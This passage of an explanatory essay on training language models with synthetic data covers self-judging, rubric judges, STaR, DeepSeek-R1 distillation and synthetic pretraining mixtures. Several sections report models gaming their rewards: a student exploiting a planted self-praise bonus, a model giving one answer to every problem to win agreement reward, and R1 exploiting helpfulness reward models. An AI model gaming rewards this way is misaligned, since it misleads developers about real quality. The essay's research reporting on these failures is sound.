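Measured gaps are usually much smaller than the 33 points in the example. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from pretrained models and tried several ways of having each model judge its own answers. For the largest Qwen2 model (72 billion parameters), three of these methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points, because the methods made partly different mistakes. For the smallest models, nearly every method gave a gap of zero or less on mathematics, even though the models could solve some of the problems.

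On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model got 9% of its attempts right, and filtering raised this to 26%. Filtering did not help the 7-billion-parameter version, which could not check its answers well enough even though checking a sudoku takes only a few simple rules. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models saw many examples of mathematics being checked during pretraining, but few of sudoku.

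The gap also disappeared on trivia, because a model that can't answer a question correctly usually can't identify the correct answer either. The largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than one percentage point.

Facts that a model has only partly learned are an exception. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, and more training usually closed the gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with real events, depending on how much people had written about them. For instance, neither could reliably recall or recognise winning lottery numbers from the early 2000s. The researchers supplied the candidate answers in these tests, so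 the results don't directly measure what a model would gain by filtering its own answers.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct. A model like this, used as a judge, would let outdated answers into the training data.

### A model that supplies its own reward

Some methods take their training signal entirely from the model's own judgment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues (2024), in which one model writes answers and judges them over repeated rounds. The survey warns that this may amplify the model's systematic biases.

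For problems with a short final answer, a simpler check is to compare the model's answers with one another. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempt each problem 32 times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise, so training used no answer key. On two of three training sets, the model's best score on unfamiliar contest problems was about double its score before training, and roughly equal to that of a model trained with an answer key.

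On the third set, which had over 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to produce almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Agreement earns a full reward whether or not the answer is right, so a model that always gives the same answer always earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues could preserve the best version by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training before the collapse, but this brings back some of the outside checking that the method was meant to avoid.

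### Judges that favour their own writing

When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. Inflated scores do little harm if all the answers are inflated equally. The bias matters more when a judge compares its own writing with another model's. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a judge's preference for its own writing grows with the model's size and performance, and persists even when the judge isn't told who wrote what.

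A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* separates justified from unjustified preferences by having judges from several other model families compare the same news summaries. It counts a preference as unjustified if these judges do not share it. It then tries to correct the unjustified preferences with a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity while it judges. At best, this reversed 97% of them, more than changing the judge's instructions or training it on better verdicts did. To be usable, a correction must also leave the justified preferences unchanged.

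In Constitutional AI, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so the ranking could not be affected by a judge favoring one model's answers over another's. The judge could still favor a particular style, and the model being trained could learn to use that style over thousands of attempts during reinforcement learning.

### Students that learn to please the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether a student model would exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and instruction-following tasks. In one version, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 for praising itself. Other versions rewarded particular words, a set format or phrases that wished the user well.

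The student learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. The rest of the set-up was the same, so this is strong evidence that the bias caused the damage. The student found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Finding it took 68 steps in one run and 478 in another.

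Ordinary judge models are flawed too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the verdicts. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

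Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, and mistook related ideas for the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge. A better judge is the most direct remedy, but it costs more to run, and a developer may need it to grade every attempt.

Stopping training in time also helps, but the training judge's score can't be used to decide when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the student's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much lower the student's probability of producing the same answers was without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

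Another remedy is to keep changing what the judge rewards. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all attempts at a prompt so that their scores stayed comparable. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, and a stronger judge graded it on a separate benchmark. The score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric, compared with a peak of 69.8% and a fall of 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, the method raised the average score late in training by only 2 points. Since the peaks were close, the method mainly reduces the damage from training for too long.

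None of this helps if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

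About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for errors or unwanted content. A student can earn most of the reward by adding material, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less imbalanced, at 76% and 23%. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways it could go wrong. Some developers have added criteria that penalise known tricks, such as lengthy self-praise, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Both approaches require a person or model to spot the flaw first.

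## DeepSeek-R1: a model writes the reasoning that other models learn from

In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the judge model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned from such checks to reason at length before answering. An intermediate version of R1 wrote about 600,000 worked solutions, and DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved far more contest problems than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead.

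The idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning goes back at least to 2022.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from thousands of questions with known answers, but only ten had written-out reasoning. It used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write the reasoning for the others.

1. The model sees the ten examples and a new question, then writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
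2. If the answer is right, the researchers keep the trace.
3. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the question as a hint. The researchers keep the new trace if it reaches that answer, but delete the hint, as if the model had managed without it.
4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept. The improved model then writes the traces for the next round.

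Without the hints, the model would get no training data from questions it fails, and the loop would stall once it stopped solving new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only the ten examples. Fine-tuning on the answers without any reasoning raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

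Keeping every trace with a right answer also keeps some bad reasoning. In one example, the question was where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model reached the right answer, a tree, by reasoning that squirrels are not small dogs.

Luck explains part of this. Suppose a model solves 25 of 100 five-option questions by sound reasoning and guesses on the other 75. About 15 of the guesses will be right, so 15 of the 40 traces that pass the check (38%) are lucky guesses and useless for training. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the AIME, lucky guesses fall to about 0.3% of the traces that pass. This is one reason contest mathematics became the standard material for training models to reason. Even there, a trace can reach the right number through steps that don't follow.

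### R1-Zero: reward for the answer alone

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They skipped fine-tuning on human examples because they suspected it would limit the kinds of reasoning the model might try. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The team avoided using a model to score answers to reasoning problems because they had found that long training teaches a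 model to exploit such a scorer.

Over 10,400 training steps, this model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so some of the late improvement probably came from allowing longer attempts.

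### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four more stages.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (user requests) |
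|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with exact checks | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

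To produce the readable traces, R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and the team kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest using those as examples, and people checked the results. The developers caution that the lively "I" in R1's reasoning comes from this engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

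Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on the AIME, which the developers blame on the small size of the starting set. Another round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The reward in this round also included the share of words in the intended language, which kept the traces readable but slightly lowered performance.

The team then used rejection sampling on a large scale, having Dev2 write several answers to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with the reference when a simple rule could not. The team also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 examples, to which the team added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. The full set had 804,745 examples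 averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the examples and over 90% of the tokens.

As in STaR, the team fine-tuned the original base model on this set instead of continuing from Dev2. The resulting model, Dev3, could therefore learn from Dev2 only through this text. It still scored 78.1% on the AIME, four points more than Dev2. The most likely explanation is the filter, which kept only Dev2's successful attempts.

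The last stage of training added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When they were used for more steps, the model learned to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse. Most of the gain in this stage was on benchmarks of human preference, such as AlpacaEval. R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read, beat R1 on graduate science questions and scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1's 78.8%.

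DeepSeek estimates the computing cost of all this at $294,000, assuming $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. R1-Zero cost $202,000, the later training $82,000, and creating the fine-tuning data $10,000. The total excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### Copying R1 or learning by trial and error

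DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on the same 800,000 examples.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
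| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but much lower on science and programming, so it was not a better model overall. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an outside evaluation on mostly Chinese material, found that distillation from R1 raised overall performance by only 1.63% for the Qwen models and 2.65% for the Llama models. Three students got worse at understanding text, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse at planning.

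DeepSeek tested whether a small model would do as well if it went through R1-Zero's training itself. It trained the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | AIME, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
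| Fine-tuning on R1's data | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Copying the traces produced higher scores than reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on the AIME. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a trace gives it a target for each of several thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a good way of reasoning until the model happens to try it, while a trace shows the model one from the start.

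The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is fair for a developer who can download R1's traces but not for one who has to build the teacher model first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Others have since improved reinforcement learning at this size, and the gap has narrowed. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the DAPO model, trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen base, averaged 93.6% on the paper's reasoning tests, ahead of a model distilled from R1 at 91.4%. Both scores are close to the maximum, so there is little room for a difference to show. On harder contests, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found a distilled model well ahead of the same DAPO model,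 by 50.0% to 32.9% on the 2025 AIME and 34.6% to 13.8% on a Harvard-MIT contest.

### How few traces are enough

The distilled model in that comparison had trained on only 920 of R1's traces, while the DAPO model had trained on 17,000 prompts, with many attempts at each. The 920 prompts came from older AIME contests, which probably helped the distilled model on the newer ones, but its lead on the Harvard-MIT contest suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the AIME.

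Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had similar success fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. When the fine-tuned model was answering questions, they appended the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, and it often went back and corrected a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

So few examples can't teach much mathematics. They probably taught the model to use what it already knew, as with GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*. Here, that meant working at length, checking its work and trying other approaches. More data still helps, but each additional example helps much less. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen base model scored 16.8%, the student trained on 920 traces scored 61.2%, and DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. The last figure comes from a separate evaluation, so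 the comparison is approximate.

The choice of teacher matters too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on 100,000 traces from its trillion-parameter model. These students consistently beat counterparts trained on 800,000 traces from R1. The paper credits the clearer, step-by-step layout of its traces, but the comparison changed both the teacher and the layout, so it can't separate their effects. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the structure and quality of traces matter more than their number, and that adding data sometimes lowers performance.

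### A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's traces never sees its own mistakes. When it later makes one, it has to continue from a kind of text that was missing from its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it, token by token:

score of a token = log(teacher's probability for it) − log(student's probability for it)

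Suppose the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher, given the same preceding text, assigns it 0.05, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.8, the score is about +0.47, and training makes the token more likely. The average score is at most zero, and is zero only when the two models agree.

The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a signal for every token, as in copying. The method needs no answer key. The drawback is that a high score means only that the teacher would have written something similar, so the student also picks up the teacher's errors. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. These probabilities are easy to get from an open-weight model but often impossible to get from a rival's commercial service.

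Recent open models differ in how much they rely on a teacher. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon were fine-tuned on solutions written by other companies' models, while Ring-Zero, like R1-Zero, was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. A model trained by reinforcement learning can also write the reasoning traces used to train the next model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

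Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. One way to tell is to compare its average success rate on a single attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports both figures for five versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME.

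| Version | Training examples or prompts | Average success per attempt | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 46.9 |
| SimpleRL (reinforcement learning) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.7 |
| ORZ (reinforcement learning) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 65.9 |
| DAPO (reinforcement learning) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 71.3 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 82.7 |

SimpleRL fits the sceptical view. Its average score rose by more than 10 points, but it solved hardly any more problems within eight attempts. The Autodata student showed the same pattern in science, on a smaller scale. DAPO, however, raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 24 points.

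Even that isn't conclusive, because eight attempts are few. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, it has a 34% chance of solving it within 8 attempts and a 96% chance within 64. The base model might have solved some of DAPO's apparently new problems with more attempts.

GRPO needs at least one success per group, which also favours the sceptics. With 16 attempts per group and a 1% success rate, about 15% of groups contain a success. At 0.01%, only about one in 600 does. Consistent with this, base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME in DeepSeek's early experiments, while larger ones did. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of the success to the mathematics and code in pretraining, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

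But the success rate on a hard problem can change as the model masters easier ones. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues describe as an approximation to reinforcement learning, GPT-J at first added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and longer ones almost never. Without hints, it generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had become good at numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%. In a later experiment with hints and longer sums, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit problems, lengths it had never trained on.

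It would be odd to say GPT-J could add such numbers all along. The sceptical view seems right about short training runs on problems of mixed difficulty, where training mostly makes the model more reliable. But when hard problems are built from easier ones, repeated training can let a model reach answers it would almost never have reached by sampling.

### Do the traces have to be correct?

When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied traces to get more right answers, they also got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on these traces were worse. In arithmetic, the written-out steps became nonsense and the models stopped improving. Similarly, the survey of reasoning data describes work in which choosing traces whose steps were relevant and followed from one another improved results more than checking the final answer did.

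By contrast, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites earlier findings that flawed traces can help a student model, and investigates whether they can supplement correct traces when those are scarce. One plausible reason is that a trace teaches behaviour as well as facts. In a sample from R1's fine-tuning data, the model derives a formula, writes that it "seems too simplified", rechecks its steps and confirms the result. A student can learn to check its work from this passage whether or not the formula is right.

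*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this theoretically in a simplified reasoning task. Fine-tuning a student on the traces of a model trained by reinforcement learning makes the student about as efficient as its teacher, and avoids an exponential increase in the computation needed to find an answer. The traces work because they include wrong steps and the backtracking that follows them.

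The two sides are partly talking about different errors. A mistake that the trace later corrects is useful. A wrong conclusion to an orderly argument may do little harm to a student model that has already learned the subject, because it mainly picks up the argument's form. Steps unrelated to the answer are more harmful, especially to a student like GPT-J, which had to learn addition from the steps themselves.

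STaR's hints raise a related problem, because a model given the answer can write a justification instead of a solution. In one STaR experiment, the model wrote that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at an airport, then chose "train station", the option marked as correct, because it had learned that the hint was always right.

*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several ways of using known answers. Performance rose when the model saw the answer only for questions it had failed, and either explained it or corrected its earlier reasoning, but fell when the model saw the answer every time. Zelikman and colleagues had also given hints only after failures. Longer traces led to clearly worse results in this study, so the long reasoning that helped R1 is not always good training data.

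### Copying from rivals

If training on a thousand traces can greatly improve a model, a company's outputs are valuable to its competitors. In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. If so, DeepSeek could have gained some of the benefits of OpenAI's work at a fraction of the cost.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by those models. They say they did not deliberately add synthetic data at that stage.

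DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The model's training data before this could not have included o1's output, yet after reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe could work without them.

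The replications show that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but they don't rule out that it did. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, and any copied data could be a tiny amount. A thousand traces of the average length in R1's fine-tuning set come to about 5 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion.

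## A thousand-model experiment: mixing model-written text into pretraining

Many developers now deliberately add synthetic data to pretraining, in far larger amounts than in post-training. Several recent models were pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, compared with the 4.3 billion in R1's fine-tuning set. At that volume, each token has to take little compute to generate, and people can read only a tiny sample of the text.

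Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested when model-written text helps. The team, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using more than 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics chip). Training only on web pages that a model had rewritten was no better than training on ordinary web text. But when there was plenty of data, models trained on a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same quality 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary text alone.

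### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Microsoft's phi models, which first appeared in 2023, made textbook-style data well known. A model starts with a topic and writes a lesson about it from its own knowledge. The hope is that clear explanations teach more per token than ordinary web pages. According to Kang and colleagues, phi-4's developers reported in 2024 that such text was especially good for reasoning, but acknowledged that it had less factual grounding and could make a model invent more facts.

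In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, in which a model rewrites an existing web page in another style instead of drawing on its own knowledge.

Kang and colleagues produced both kinds of text with Mistral 7B, a small open model. For the textbooks, the model took the themes of a web page, outlined a ten-chapter book, and wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The intended readers ranged from schoolchildren to experts. One outline was for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. For the rephrased text, the researchers used one prompt to produce an article in the style of Wikipedia and another to produce questions and answers.

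One of the pages was a shop's advertisement for an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a Porsche's engine. According to the advertisement, the part has twice the cooling area of the factory-fitted ("stock") one and bolts into the same place. Mistral turned this into nine questions and answers, including these three:

| Generated question | Generated answer | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
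| What is the purpose of the increased size of the cooler? | Greater thermal efficiency, which means cooler air to the engine | Yes |
| What is the cooling area of the stock unit? | 100% more cooling area than the stock unit | No, this describes the new part |
| Where will the bolts for the cooler be installed? | Bolts in stock location with minor modifications | No, the model mistook the verb "bolts" for a noun |

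The Wikipedia-style version avoided these mistakes but added praise of its own, calling the part "an ideal choice".

### How the team fitted a scaling law

Kang and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The team averaged the loss over English text that included books, scientific papers, court opinions and film subtitles.

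Loss falls in a regular way as training data grows, so a few small runs can predict a larger one. For a model of fixed size, the team used this formula:

L(D) = E + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and B and β describe how quickly the loss falls as D grows. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data of that kind. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of each mixture and fitted E, B and β to the results. It then trained models on 200 billion tokens of six of the mixtures to check the predictions, which were off by 0.41% on average.

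A second set of runs kept the data at 50 billion tokens and varied model size, N, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The formula had the same shape, L(N) = E + A/N^α, and predicted the loss of the largest models to within 0.30%. The team then fitted one formula with both terms to about 700 runs.

These checks support the curves within the range of the experiments and slightly beyond. Kang and colleagues also extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the data in their largest run, but the curves are untested at that scale.

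### What each mixture did

The table compares each kind of synthetic text with web text alone, for models with 1 billion parameters.

| | Synthetic text only | One third synthetic | Two thirds synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | About the same | Much better | Much better |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse |

Two sources work better together than either does alone partly because each has gaps in its vocabulary. Kang and colleagues counted words and found that every training set lacked some that were common in the test text, and the models predicted those words badly. Rephrased text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web, but it was also cleaner and more coherent. Vocabulary doesn't explain everything, though, because the plain web text had the most similar vocabulary to the test text and still did worse than the mixtures.

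The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is the ratio between the amounts of data needed to reach the same loss, and it can be large even when the difference in loss is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that web text gives a loss of 2.50 + 1.2/D^0.3, with D in billions of tokens, and that a mixture follows the same formula with 2.45 in place of 2.50. After 100 billion tokens, the mixture's loss is 2.75, and a model would need 183 billion tokens of web text to match it, a speed-up of 1.8. After 1 trillion tokens, the speed-up is 3.8, although the gap in loss is still 0.05. So the 5 to 10 times speed-up applies only to large amounts of data.

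The mixture with one third Wikipedia-style rewrites had the lowest estimated floor. But the same method gave textbooks alone a lower floor than web text, even though the models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse, so I trust the measured losses much more than the floors.

Synthetic text may also help larger models less. With the data held at 50 billion tokens, models trained only on rephrased text fell behind those trained on web text as model size grew, and a mix with two-thirds synthetic text went from slightly better than a mix with one-third to slightly worse. Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so their results don't cover what happens when each model writes the data for the next.

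### Thirty percent or seventy?

To find the best share of synthetic text, the team trained about 400 more models with shares from 0% to 100%. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the team tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

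Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) got a very different answer in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*. The team, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, had small models rewrite web pages in four teaching formats. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half filtered web text |
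|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The same filtered web text scored 11.82 without rewriting, and the best collection of human-written pages scored 13.77. The Meta experiment used unfiltered web pages as its baseline, so rewriting might have helped there only because it cleaned up poor text that most developers would have filtered out. In the Hugging Face experiment, rewriting also helped when the pages were already good.

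Mixing was better than rewritten text alone here too, but the best share was between 60% and 80%, at least twice what Kang and colleagues had found. The results most likely differ because the two teams measured different things. Loss on ordinary prose rises when a model gets worse at predicting how people write. Most of the benchmarks consist of questions, and a model trained on millions of tutorials and worked problems has had a lot of practice at answering them. The gains also varied between benchmarks. Table-style rewrites raised the score on a reading comprehension test by nearly 19 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for an everyday situation, from 9.25 to 7.66. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before choosing a proportion.

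The teams agree that using a large model for this job wastes money. In Kang and colleagues' test, rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were consistently better training data than those by a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one brought no further gain and was worse at the Wikipedia style. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were usually enough. With mathematics problems written by Google's Gemma 3, the student model scored 15.31 when the Gemma model had 1 billion parameters and 14.76 when it had 27 billion. A more complicated prompt, which told the model to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters.

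A strong teacher model that writes reasoning traces has skills that the student lacks. A model that rewrites a page only needs to understand that page, so extra ability adds little.

### Why a rewrite can teach more than a repeat

Developers who run short of good text can also train on the same text several times, which works for a few passes. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) shows an extreme case, in which two small models trained on the same 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text 32 times. Their loss on unseen text was lowest after about five passes, then rose by more than 2.7 as they memorized the training text. That rise means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell to about a fifteenth of its best value.

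*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a trillion-parameter model, directly compares repetition with rephrasing. The developers trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, each with ten passes over the same information. They then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over each version | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
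| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to predict a repeated sentence from its exact wording. After ten readings of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model can complete "Marie Curie was born in" and has nothing more to learn from the sentence. It may still fail when asked which famous physicist came from Warsaw. A rephrased sentence makes it predict the same fact from different words.

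But variety among the ten passes explains only part of the gain. About 70% of it came from replacing the original text with a single rephrasing, also repeated ten times. The rewritten text may have been easier to learn from, or the rewriter may have added details from its own training. The developers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning of its source, which makes the second explanation less likely.

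Moonshot AI used the method cautiously for the final model, rephrasing each collection at most twice. It still lists factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity as problems with using the method on a larger scale.

### Opposite recipes in 2026

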